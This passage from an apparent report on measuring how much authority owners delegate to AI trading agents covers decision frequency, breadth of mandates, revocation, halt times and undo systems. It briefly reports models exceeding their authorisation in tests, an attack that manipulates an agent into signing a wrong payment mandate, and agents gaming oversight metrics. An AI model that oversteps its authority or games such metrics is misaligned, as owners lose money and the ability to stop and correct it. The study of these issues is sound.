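*D* is the number of delegated decisions in a period. *I* is the number of times the principal settled something, including the original instruction. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* similarly divides coding agents' work into turns, which it defines as runs of activity "bounded by human input". Anthropic's count of actions per prompt also resembles this rate, but it includes actions that involve no decision.

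The table applies the formula to the first month of the $10,000 account, assuming the owner gives one instruction and then leaves the agent alone. It includes the ROAR rule for comparison. The agent's behaviour in each row is invented.

| Instruction | What the agent settles | *D* | *I* | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10 shares of Ford today | The time and price of one purchase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
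| Buy $100 of ROAR after each 2% fall | What "a day" means; the six purchases follow automatically | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buy dividend stocks, within the two caps | What counts as a dividend stock, and ten purchases | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Grow this $10,000 (active agent) | A time frame, a risk limit, eight initial purchases, then two trades a day for 20 days | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Grow this $10,000 (passive agent) | A time frame, a risk limit and one index fund | 3 | 1 | 3 |

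The last two rows have the same instruction, so the rate measures how much discretion an agent exercises rather than how much it was granted. The passive agent scores lower than the dividend agent, although its owner gave it far more freedom.

Suppose one of the dividend companies cuts its payment and the agent asks whether to sell. The owner's answer counts as a second intervention, which halves the rate to 5.5 even though the agent still made 11 decisions. A platform should therefore publish *D* alongside the rate. It should also leave answers to trivial questions out of the intervention count, or an agent could lower its rate by asking the owner to confirm things the instruction had already settled.

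Similarly, an approval counts as an intervention only if the principal considered the proposal. Ruth and Owen, the invented customers with planted errors among their proposals, each received 190 genuine proposals. If Ruth examined 90% of them, she settled about 171 and left 19 to the agent. Her original instruction brings her interventions to 172, so her rate is 19 ÷ 172, or about 0.1. If Owen examined 10%, he settled 19 and left 171 to the agent, so with his original instruction his rate is 171 ÷ 20, or about 8.6. These estimates are rough because ten planted errors are too few to measure attention precisely, but they distinguish two customers with identical approval rates.

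### Running time and METR's time horizon

Two better-known figures can look like measures of delegation: how long an agent runs without a person stepping in, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time.

Capability tests and usage data can give very different figures for the same model. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while Anthropic found that about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic took this as a sign that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle. But it cautioned that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR tests models without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in ordinary use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it.

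METR (2026) has warned that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. Models usually finish a task much faster than a person would. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

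A model whose owner tells it to buy 10 shares of Ford makes only one delegated decision, however long its time horizon. METR's tasks are well specified and have success criteria that a computer can check, so the model has little say over what to aim for. An agent told to "grow this $10,000" has much more say, because it has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge whether it succeeded.

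Running time depends partly on the model's speed. A faster model could choose ten companies in two minutes instead of twenty while exercising the same discretion. Running time also depends on who uses the product and for what. Anthropic suggested that Claude Code's longest turns shortened after mid-January partly because its user base had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

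### Is frequency the wrong thing to measure?

A customer might choose a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, name one fund for each, and run a script that restores those proportions every trading day. The script could trade 252 times a year while deciding almost nothing. Critics of frequency as a measure could reasonably question the point of counting those trades.

Under the counting rules, the trades in this example don't count as decisions, because the customer chose the funds and the proportions and the trades follow automatically. If an agent had chosen the 60/40 split, that would count as one decision, and each fund it picked would count as another. The turnover ratio would be the same for both accounts.

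Better counting only partly answers the objection, because the formula still gives every decision the same weight. Five hundred choices of when to place an order would count for more than one decision to put the whole account into a single company, even after dividing by the number of interventions. Similarly, the SEC does not treat frequent advice as decisive, and pension law drops its frequency condition once an adviser has discretion.

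Frequency is more useful for planning supervision. If an agent misunderstands "dividend stocks" on the first morning but makes only two purchases a month, its owner can correct it before much has gone wrong. If it makes 50 purchases before its owner looks again, it may have repeated the mistake 50 times.

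## Breadth: how many choices the instruction leaves open

Breadth is how many materially different actions the mandate leaves open to the agent. Deciding when to buy Ford shares and deciding which company to put $10,000 into each count as one delegated decision, but they differ in breadth. Buying Ford at 2:15 and buying it at 3:00 are different actions, though the difference is immaterial to most owners.

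### The choices inside an order

Every order involves six decisions: whether to trade, which security, whether to buy or sell, how much, at what price, and when. The simplest measure of breadth is how many of these the instruction leaves to the agent. This count is illustrative, and no regulator uses it.

| Instruction | What the agent chooses | Open choices | Leaving out price and time |
|---|---|---|---|
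| Buy 10 shares of Ford today | Price, time | 2 | 0 |
| Buy $5,000 of a bond with a set credit rating and maturity | Security, price, time | 3 | 1 |
| Buy dividend stocks, within the two caps | Whether to buy more, security, amount, price, time | 5 | 3 |
| Grow this $10,000 | Everything | 6 | 4 |

The last column excludes price and time because nearly every order leaves them open, and the SEC regards choosing them as ordinary work for a broker. Most of the SEC's seven examples of limited discretion leave only one or two of the other four choices open. The broker buying the bond picks the issuer. A broker who sells shares to meet a margin call picks which shares to sell and how many of each, but the call determines that the broker must sell and how much money the sale must raise.

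The main exception is the broker who acts for an absent customer and may have to decide nearly everything. The SEC limits how often such a broker may make decisions more than it limits their breadth.

"Whether to trade" should be listed as a separate choice. An agent told to buy 10 shares of Ford "if they look cheap" has only one more open choice than an agent told to buy them, but that choice is the investment decision. Kosti, who studies regulation, similarly separates a government agency's choice of whether to regulate from its choice of what the rules contain.

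The count is crude because it treats each choice as either open or closed. "Buy Ford or General Motors" and "buy any American company" both leave the choice of security open, so they get the same score. The $500 cap doesn't change the count, because it limits the amount without fixing it.

### An index from political science

Political scientists have a similar problem when they compare how much freedom different laws give to government agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, measured it for 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law they counted the main provisions and worked out what share of them let the executive branch decide something. They then checked which of 14 kinds of constraint the law imposed, such as spending limits, expiry dates and duties to report or consult. Their index is equivalent to:

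discretion = (delegating provisions ÷ all provisions) × (1 − kinds of constraint used ÷ 14)

If 10 of a law's 20 provisions delegate authority, and the law uses seven of the 14 kinds of constraint and leaves the other half unused, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On average, 28% of a law's provisions delegated authority, and the law used between four and five kinds of constraint. The average score was 0.18. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 had 71 main provisions and scored 0, while a 1969 amendment to the military draft law scored 1. The share of delegating provisions stayed fairly constant over the period, but Congress added more constraints, so discretion fell.

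We can adapt the index to an AI agent by using the six choices in place of provisions. Suppose a platform offers eight kinds of constraint: a spending limit, an expiry date, a list of banned securities, approval before each trade, a duty to ask when unsure, a right to cancel, regular reports and an outside audit. This version is also illustrative.

- **Ford order:** 2/6 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.29, since the instruction expires at the end of the day.
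- **Dividend instruction:** 5/6 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.73, since it has a spending limit.
- **Growth instruction:** 6/6 × (1 − 0/8) = 1.

The ranking is sensible, but the Ford score is surprisingly high. By this measure, an agent buying 10 shares of Ford has more discretion than the average major law gave the executive branch. The index weights every provision equally, so choosing the minute to buy counts as much as choosing the company.

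Constraints have the same problem. If the owner of the growth account adds an expiry date, weekly reports and an outside audit, its score falls to 0.63, below the dividend instruction's. The agent can still put the whole $10,000 into one small company, because reports and audits help an owner find out what the agent did without narrowing what it may do.

The index also records whether a law uses each kind of constraint, but not how many times. If the owner of the dividend account deletes the $500 cap on each company, the agent can spend all $5,000 on a single company. The instruction still scores 0.73, because the remaining $5,000 cap counts as a spending limit.

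*Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) reports real laws with this problem. Two directives on nurses and midwives set detailed training requirements, all of which belonged to one kind of constraint. They therefore scored only 0.08 for variety, the share of 12 kinds of constraint that a law uses, but 0.36 to 0.38 for frequency, the total number of constraints divided by the number of main provisions. A law setting up an infrastructure fund used seven kinds about once each, so it scored 0.58 for variety and 0.08 for frequency.

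Franchino and colleagues conclude that counting every constraint has fewer problems. That count would reflect the missing $500 cap but would not distinguish a $500 cap from a $5 million one.

### The delegation set

Economists describe an agent's discretion by its delegation set, the set of actions it may choose from. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the idea to Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s. In his model, the agent knows something about the circumstances that the principal does not. The principal chooses which actions to permit, and the agent takes the one it prefers.

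If the actions lie along a line, such as the percentage of an account held in shares, the principal can permit everything between a lower limit *d*₁ and an upper limit *d*₂. The breadth of the agent's discretion is then:

breadth = *d*₂ − *d*₁

Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, uses speed limits as an example. Drivers can see the traffic and the weather, and the government cannot, so letting drivers choose their speed makes use of what they know. But reckless drivers would choose badly. A limit restrains them, though it also slows careful drivers on an empty road. The more drivers share the government's view of safety, the higher the limit should be. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why managers face spending caps, according to Kleiner's *Optimal delegation*.

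A worked example shows when a wider range helps. Let *a* be the fraction of an account that the agent puts into shares, with the rest in cash. Let *θ* be the fraction that would be best for the owner, which depends on market conditions that only the agent can judge. The agent likes risk more than the owner does, so it aims for *θ* + *b*. The owner's loss is the squared gap between what she gets and what would have been best:

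loss = (*a* − *θ*)²

Suppose *b* is 0.3, so the agent always wants 30 percentage points too much in shares, and every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the owner fixes the fraction at 50%, her typical error (the square root of the average loss) is 29 points. If she lets the agent choose anything from 0 to 100%, the error is 27 points. If she lets it choose but caps shares at 70%, the error falls to 23 points. Even with a bias this large, the agent knows enough for some discretion to be worthwhile, but the owner does better by limiting it.

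In this example the best cap is 1 − *b*, as long as *b* is no more than one half. An agent that wants only 10 points too much should have a cap of 90%. At *b* = 0.5 the cap is 50%, and because the agent always wants at least that much, it always chooses 50% and has no real discretion. This fits Holmström's general finding that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to her own. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed in *Optimal delegation* that an unbroken range is the best kind of set when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

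The owner of an AI agent is unlikely to know *b*. Armstrong studied a principal who is unsure what the agent wants, and found that she should allow less discretion when the agent is more likely to be untrustworthy. The owner may also have no idea how likely each market condition is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule that minimizes her worst-case loss. It finds that, with fixed limits, no cap improves on letting the agent choose freely if *b* is one half or less, while the best rule for a larger *b* fixes the fraction at 50%.

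She can do better by setting the limits partly at random. At *b* = 0.5, the worst-case loss with fixed limits is 0.25. If she fixes the fraction at 25% with probability one third, and otherwise allows anything from 50% to 100%, the loss falls to about 0.19. The best rule He and colleagues found lowers it to about 0.17. That rule always permits one default, here about 41% in shares, and never permits anything between that and 59%. It may also permit a range above 59%, with limits set at random. The gap prevents the agent from raising the fraction only slightly, so the agent leaves the default only when conditions favour a big change.

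The better guarantee depends on setting limits by lottery, which few people would want for their savings. But organisations do use defaults with gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a dean lets a department make a standard salary offer and allows a much higher range only for an exceptional candidate.

An owner who types "Grow this $10,000" permits nearly every action the account allows. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers an even broader grant, and shows that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI system only if their values are almost perfectly aligned. Delegating particular decisions requires less alignment, and a capable agent with somewhat different values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little.

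The size of the set of choices doesn't measure the stakes. A range from 0 to 70% is equally wide in a $500 account and a $500,000 account. An agent choosing among 400 large companies that pay dividends has many more choices than one choosing between a Treasury fund and stock options on one small company, but the stock options could lose everything.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) brings in the stakes through what it calls a delegation envelope. An action falls inside the envelope only if the probability that the principal's rules authorise it is high enough, and the threshold rises with the severity of the action:

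probability that the action is authorised ≥ *α*(severity)

Suppose *α* is 80% for a $50 purchase and 95% for a $500 one. An agent that is 90% sure a company counts as a dividend stock may buy $50 of it without asking, but must ask before buying $500. The envelope for the same instruction therefore shrinks as the sums grow.

### Uncertainty in bits

Breadth can also be measured by how hard it is to predict the agent's action from the instruction. Information theory has a standard measure of uncertainty, entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If the agent takes each possible action *a* with probability *p*(*a*) once the instruction is known, the remaining uncertainty is:

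*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

The breadth of a mandate is measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. This use of bits is illustrative, and no court or regulator measures mandates this way.

The instruction "buy 10 shares of Ford" leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about the company. "Buy Ford or General Motors" leaves 1 bit if the agent is equally likely to pick either. If it is equally likely to pick any of 512 dividend-paying companies, there are 9 bits. The measure therefore separates instructions that the simple count treats as equal. It can also show how much a parameter narrows the choice. If the owner adds that the company must have raised its dividend for 25 years, and this leaves 64 equally likely companies, the uncertainty falls by 3 bits, to 6.

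A platform could estimate the probabilities by giving an agent the same instruction and the same market data many times in a simulation. If the agent buys one company in half the runs and each of two others in a quarter of them, *H* is 1.5 bits.

Unfortunately, those runs would measure how much the agent's choices vary from run to run. An agent that picks one of the 512 companies at random would score 9 bits, while one that studies all 512 and picks the same one every time would score zero, even though both chose the company themselves.

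The ROAR rule causes a different error. If the share price has a 10% chance of falling 2% on any given day, the owner has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty each day about whether the agent will buy, but none of it comes from a decision by the agent. Holding the market data constant removes this uncertainty, but it also gives the careful stock-picker a score of zero.

A better test would give different agents the same instruction and data. If eight models all buy Ford, the instruction probably determined which company to buy, whereas if they buy eight different companies (3 bits), it left the choice open. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that learned from similar text might all favour the same famous companies. Like the size of a set, bits don't measure the stakes. A choice between two nearly identical money market funds counts as 1 bit, and so does a choice between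 cash and a single risky share.

### How specific is "specific"?

Under the last of the SEC's seven examples, a broker may choose a security, or choose within a type of security, inside "specific parameters established by the customer". The Federal Register release does not specify how specific the parameters must be. Because a prompt is a set of parameters, this may be the most important gap in the list for AI agents.

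In the bond example, the similarity of the candidates probably matters more than their number. A credit rating and a maturity can leave a broker with many bonds to choose from, but those bonds carry roughly similar risks over the same period, so the customer gets much the same investment whichever issuer the broker picks. By contrast, two companies that both pay dividends can have little else in common.

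This suggests asking whether a parameter is definite, meaning that two people with the same data would agree on which securities meet it, and whether it is narrow, meaning that the customer would get much the same investment from any of those securities. These questions are an interpretation of the SEC's examples, not a legal test.

| Prompt | Definite? | Narrow? | Who chose the security? |
|---|---|---|---|
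| Buy Ford | Yes | Yes | The customer |
| Buy the S&P 500 company with the highest dividend yield over the past year | Yes | Yes, barring a tie | The customer, perhaps without knowing its name |
| Buy a bond with this rating and maturity | Yes | Mostly | The customer for the most part, though the agent picks the issuer |
| Buy an American share that costs less than $1,000 | Yes | No | The agent |
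| Buy dividend stocks | Mostly | No | The agent |
| Buy a solid company | No | No | The agent |

The $1,000 limit is precise, but it rules out very few options. A platform that checked only whether a prompt contained numbers would wrongly conclude that the customer had made the choice.

The highest-yield prompt is the hardest case because the result may surprise the customer. But she wrote the rule, and the agent only looked up the answer.

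The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Field v. Clark*, as Epstein and O'Halloran recount. It regarded Congress as having made the decision itself when a law required the President to suspend certain provisions if particular events occurred, because the President had only to determine whether they had. Epstein and O'Halloran object that this account overlooks the many laws whose guidance is so broad that it hardly constrains the executive. An instruction such as "Buy a solid company" is similarly broad and hardly constrains an agent.

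The SEC's example also covers a "type of security", so a broker can fit it even when the customer has not chosen the specific security. With the dividend instruction, the owner set the type of investment and the spending limit, and the agent chose the companies. It is less clear whether that is limited enough, because the instruction has no end date and doesn't mention selling. An agent could read it as permission to run a dividend portfolio indefinitely. "Spend up to $5,000 on dividend stocks by Friday, and don't sell anything" would fit the example much more safely. Neither instruction would count as specific authorisation under the CFTC's stricter rule for futures brokers.

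It can also be unclear whether parameters were "established by the customer", because an agent can write them too. Suppose an agent told to "grow this $10,000" proposes companies with yields above 4% and 25 years of rising dividends, and the owner taps "yes". The parameters are now definite, but whether she established them depends on whether she could judge them. *Carras* applied a similar test to control of an account.

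A conversation can also give the owner a real part in the choice. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify the platform, the product or the buyers. Under the common law of agency, a human agent must interpret such an instruction reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. If the dividend agent asks whether its owner prefers steady payers or high yields, her answer narrows the mandate.

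### What an agent may do, can do and does

The breadth of an agent's mandate can differ from the breadth of its access. The agent's permitted scope is what the mandate allows, its reachable scope is what its tools and credentials let it do, and its actual scope is what it does. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that the purposes for which a fiduciary may use a power are narrower than the purposes for which he could use it.

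Suppose the dividend agent trades through a Robinhood agentic account that holds the full $10,000. The instruction allows it to spend $5,000 on dividend stocks, but if the account gives it access to options and cryptocurrency, it is able to spend the whole $10,000 on those. Only the agent's obedience to the instruction protects the other $5,000. The owner could protect that money better by leaving it out of the account, or the broker could have its software reject any order above the caps.

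Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, advises trading firms to start by working out what a client's agent can and cannot do, when, and under what conditions. The answer should cover both what the agent is permitted to do and what its access makes possible. An agent told to buy 10 shares of Ford and one told to grow $10,000 can have identical credentials, so a firm that looked only at access would give them the same score. Access still matters because an agent may ignore its mandate. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had exceeded their authorisation during tests, in some cases by entering outside systems.

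When an agent's actions depart from what its owner wanted, the cause may lie well before the trade. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) separates three stages: what the client discloses, how someone translates that into a specification software can follow, and how the software executes it. The dividend owner might have forgotten to mention that she already holds a lot of bank shares. The agent might have translated "dividend stocks" into "the ten highest yields". Or it might have spent $800 on one company. A check on the size of each order would catch only the $800 purchase.

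## Revocability: whether the principal can stop or undo a choice

The owner who typed "Grow this $10,000" might change her mind. She may want to stop the agent from making more decisions, cancel its pending orders, and sell the shares it has bought. Revocability is how quickly and cheaply a principal can do these things. A principal may be able to do one but not another. For example, an agent that stops as soon as its owner tells it to may already have spent the money on something she can't return.

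### Withdrawing authority in agency law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and courts often follow it. Under these rules, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. If a customer promises a money manager a full year but dismisses him in March, his authority ends then, although she may owe him compensation for breaking the contract.

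The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the customer posts a letter on Monday and the manager has no notice of her decision until Wednesday, the trades he made on Tuesday still bind her. Authority can also end without a message, once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. Someone sent to buy a wedding present should stop on hearing that the wedding has been cancelled. An AI agent might never receive the news, or might not connect it with its task.

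The main exception to the principal's right to revoke is a power given as security. For example, a borrower may let a lender sell the borrower's shares if the loan goes unpaid. The lender can keep that power even if the borrower tries to revoke it, because it exists to protect the lender. An AI agent that manages its owner's savings has no such claim on them, so the exception does not apply.

Even after a principal tells an agent that its authority has ended, a third party can hold the principal to the agent's later acts if the third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent still has authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If a café owner tells her supplier that an assistant does the ordering, then withdraws his authority without telling the supplier, she may have to pay for his next order. Similarly, under Montana Code Annotated's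 *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), revocation ends an agency "as to every person having notice".

Software is not a person, so these rules of agency law don't apply directly to an owner and her AI agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) suggest treating agency law as a list of harms and looking for engineering that avoids them. For revocation, the engineering must ensure that the agent and everyone it deals with stop relying on the old authority.

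### Credentials and sub-agents that outlive the instruction

An AI agent proves its authority with credentials, such as the access token a brokerage issues when a customer connects the agent to their account. Revoking the token stops the agent from using it again. But a limit order the agent placed earlier may stay open for weeks, and the brokerage can fill it without the token.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which a purchase goes through after the agent appears to have stopped. The agent has queued a message and reserved something with a provider. The owner's system then cancels the task, revokes the token and detects that the agent's program has exited. A remote worker still picks up the queued message and turns the reservation into a purchase. Each signal is accurate, but the cancellation shows only that a server has received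 the request, the revocation covers only one token, and the exit ends only one program.

Agents can also start subagents and give them their own credentials. In agency law, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The owner of a software agent may not know how many subagents exist. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in popular tools for building agents. According to Zhu and Wang, it found tasks that kept running after they were cancelled or timed out, and actions that ran twice.

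Zhu and Wang propose that each provider block new actions under the withdrawn authority and account for those it had already accepted. Shutting down everything the agent started would be too broad, because a sub-agent may also be working for someone else. If any provider can't confirm that it has done both, the system reports the result as indeterminate rather than assuming the agent has stopped. In their tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through in all three runs that relied on cancelling the task or withdrawing authority centrally, but not in the two runs that added a block at the provider. The tests were small and used no real providers, and the method can't cover a provider that won't report what it has accepted.

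*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual form of revocation, in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Other firms' systems then refuse any agent that presents a credential they know to be revoked, so, as in agency law, revocation works only once notice reaches them. That notice may arrive slowly, because companies are designing signed records of authority that anyone can check offline. IETF's *Revocation Statement* (2026), a working draft of an internet standard, notes that other parties can't carry and check a "revoked" flag on the issuer's server as they can these signed records.

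### Halt time and exposure

Halt time is how long it takes from the decision to stop an agent until it can commit its principal to nothing more. Exposure is what the agent can commit in that time. As an illustrative formula, which no regulator uses:

exposure = orders per minute × size of each order × halt time in minutes

An agent that places two $500 orders a minute and takes ten minutes to stop will commit $10,000 in that time, which is all of the growth account. If a spending cap allows the agent only $3,000 more, it will reach the cap after three minutes. The cash in the account is a weaker limit, because an agent that can also sell may spend the same money several times.

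A few developers have published halt times. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of models in the company's research within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system checks each job's permission when the job next requests output from the model, and the delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) measured how long a system for controlling agents' actions took to start rejecting revoked certificates. The system checked for revocations every five seconds, and the delay averaged 2.6 seconds, with a maximum of 5.2.

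If an agent places two orders a minute, one or two orders go through during a 35-second halt time, and usually none during a five-second one. But neither halt time comes from a brokerage. LexBlog reported that Robinhood warns customers in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

Halt time also excludes the time the principal takes to notice a problem, which is often much longer. If the owner first looks at her phone after half an hour, the agent in the example will have run out of cash 20 minutes earlier, and a halt time of 35 seconds is no better than one of ten minutes. Companies can be slow too. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

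Stopping an agent quickly can also do damage. An agent might buy shares and then an option that limits the loss if they fall. If its owner stops it between the two trades, she has the shares without the protection.

### What it costs to reverse a finished action

Reversal cost can be expressed as a share of the sum at stake:

reversal cost = (sum at stake − sum recovered + fees) ÷ sum at stake

A cost of 0% means the principal gets everything back, and 100% means she gets nothing. The formula and the amounts in the table are illustrative.

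| Finished action | What the principal can do | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Placed a $500 limit order that nobody has filled | Cancel it | 0 |
| Bought $500 of shares | Sell them, here for $490 | 2% |
| Signed a $5,000 contract with a supplier | Negotiate a way out, here for $1,000 | 20% |
| Sent $500 of cryptocurrency to a stranger's wallet | Ask for it back | 100% if the stranger refuses |
| Sent a message to a client | Apologise or correct it | No sum to divide by |

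The cost of reversing a trade depends on when the owner does it. If the shares have fallen by 40%, selling them recovers only $300 of a $500 purchase, and if they have risen, selling them makes a profit. A platform should therefore separate the cost of trading (fees and the gap between buying and selling prices) from changes in the market. The trading cost is tiny for Ford shares but can be substantial for an obscure option, or for a holding large enough that selling it lowers a small company's share price.

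An agent that buys cryptocurrency on an exchange can usually sell it again, much like shares, but a payment to someone else is hard to reverse because there is no bank in between to void it. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes refundable payments for agents' purchases in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The design follows the practice of online shops, which commonly reserve an item first and treat the order as fulfilled only after shipment or collection.

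A message can do more harm than any payment in the table. If the agent tells a client that her supplier is about to go bankrupt, the client will still know this after the message is deleted. Canceling a contract can also cost more than the contract's price if the other side has already spent money on the work.

### Undo systems for AI agents

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in the table are illustrative.

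| Class | Can the principal undo it? | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Looking up a price | Act |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Nearly, at a limited cost that she can know in advance | Booking a hotel with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
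| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access an account | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No | Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Never act alone |

A share purchase doesn't fit neatly. The owner can sell the shares, which suggests R2, but she can't know the cost until she does.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call. They labelled 62% as having no effect, but of the 203 tools that do change something, they labelled 57% irreversible. Anthropic rated 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample irreversible. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of available tools and the second is a share of actions taken, most of which may have been routine. The tool labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with the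 draft label for only 75 and usually thought the others were harder to undo than the draft label indicated.

Their experiments also showed that undoing one mistake can cause another. They had a program edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and then restored a copy saved before both changes. In all eight tests, this removed both the program's edit and the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. Similarly, restoring a portfolio to yesterday's holdings would also sell anything the owner had bought on her own this morning.

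Most undo systems for agents adapt an idea from databases called the saga pattern, which pairs each step with another that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM plans the compensating steps in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what the agents have done, and a separate "Undo Agent" works back through the list to undo it. These systems work best when the compensating step restores the earlier state. An agent that has bought shares can pair the purchase with a sale, but it can't guarantee that the shares will sell for what it paid.

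*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why some choices can't be undone by separating what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always delete the agent's memory of a purchase, but that doesn't reverse the purchase. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the field, especially for outside effects such as payments. Well-known tests of agents check whether an action was correct, not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

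An agent usually acts through other companies' services, so undoing its actions would require those companies' help. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that every service return undo instructions with its response, including any deadline. If a task used several services, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole task. Some services might undo the action but keep the payment. For actions that cannot be compensated for afterwards, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation before the agent acts.

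### Spending mandates that expire

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, limits an agent's authority before it spends anything. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, lets an agent buy things while the user is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the steps:

1. The user approves a signed mandate containing her conditions, such as a budget and a list of acceptable products, and leaves.
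2. The agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions and signs for it with its own key.
3. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment details check the purchase against the mandate before it goes through.

The checks must reject expired mandates and any attempt to use the same signed purchase twice. AP2 also supports a total budget and a maximum number of purchases, according to *ActWithin* (2026). These limits cap the user's possible losses even if she never notices a problem.

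AP2 relies mainly on expiry in place of revocation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving each mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate for gold sneakers in AP2's *Agent Authorization* lasts one hour. Neither document explains how to revoke a mandate early, though developers may add fields from the underlying credential standard, including a field for checking a credential's status. A user could presumably also ask the company that supplies the payment details to refuse the agent.

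A mandate that expires after an hour gives an agent enough time to buy sneakers that are in stock. But one example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, which might take months. The mandate would have to stay valid that long, and the user could change her mind or buy the shoes herself in the meantime. The current specification doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so AP2 also leaves open how a user would withdraw authority from a sub-agent.

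A mandate can't protect the user from a choice that meets her conditions but isn't what she wanted. Aviv and colleagues showed on a test system that an attacker can get an agent to sign a valid mandate for the wrong purchase by manipulating the information the agent sees. The signed records can help in a dispute, but AP2 doesn't determine who wins.

### Revocation as a reason for less oversight

The right to revoke an agent's authority at any time can reduce the need for other oversight, depending on how much the agent does before its principal stops it and how much of that she can undo. Suppose an agent makes two $500 share purchases a month, its owner checks the account monthly, and selling the shares costs 2%. Leaving aside changes in the market, undoing a month of mistakes costs her about $20, so approving each purchase in advance would hardly be worth the trouble. An owner with the same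 right to revoke could lose $10,000 in ten minutes if her agent instead sends two $500 crypto payments a minute.

The right to stop or undo a choice protects only a principal who notices the problem in time, and the legal cases on churning show how easily customers miss it. The widow in *Hecht* knew about most of her broker's trades but not the risks, so she had no reason to stop him. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain their actions so that users can better understand when and how to reverse them. That would help with a single bad purchase, but perhaps less with churning.

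Undo systems may make principals less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for standard ways to reverse agents' actions, much as banks void fraudulent transactions, but warns that users could then have less incentive to monitor their agents. If a bank refunds a mistake that a user didn't bother to look for, someone else may have to bear the cost.

The law does not treat discretion as limited just because the customer can end it. The SEC asks whether a broker can trade without consulting the customer, and its examples of temporary discretion depend on how long the authority is meant to last, not on how easily the customer could withdraw it. Principals can nearly always revoke an agent's authority, so if revocability limited discretion, hardly any investment adviser would have full discretion over a client's account.

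## Combining the measures into levels

A brokerage deciding how closely to watch an agent would find one level easier to use than four measures. Several published scales give AI agents a level of autonomy, but they rank agents by different things, so an agent can be near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

### What the published scales rank

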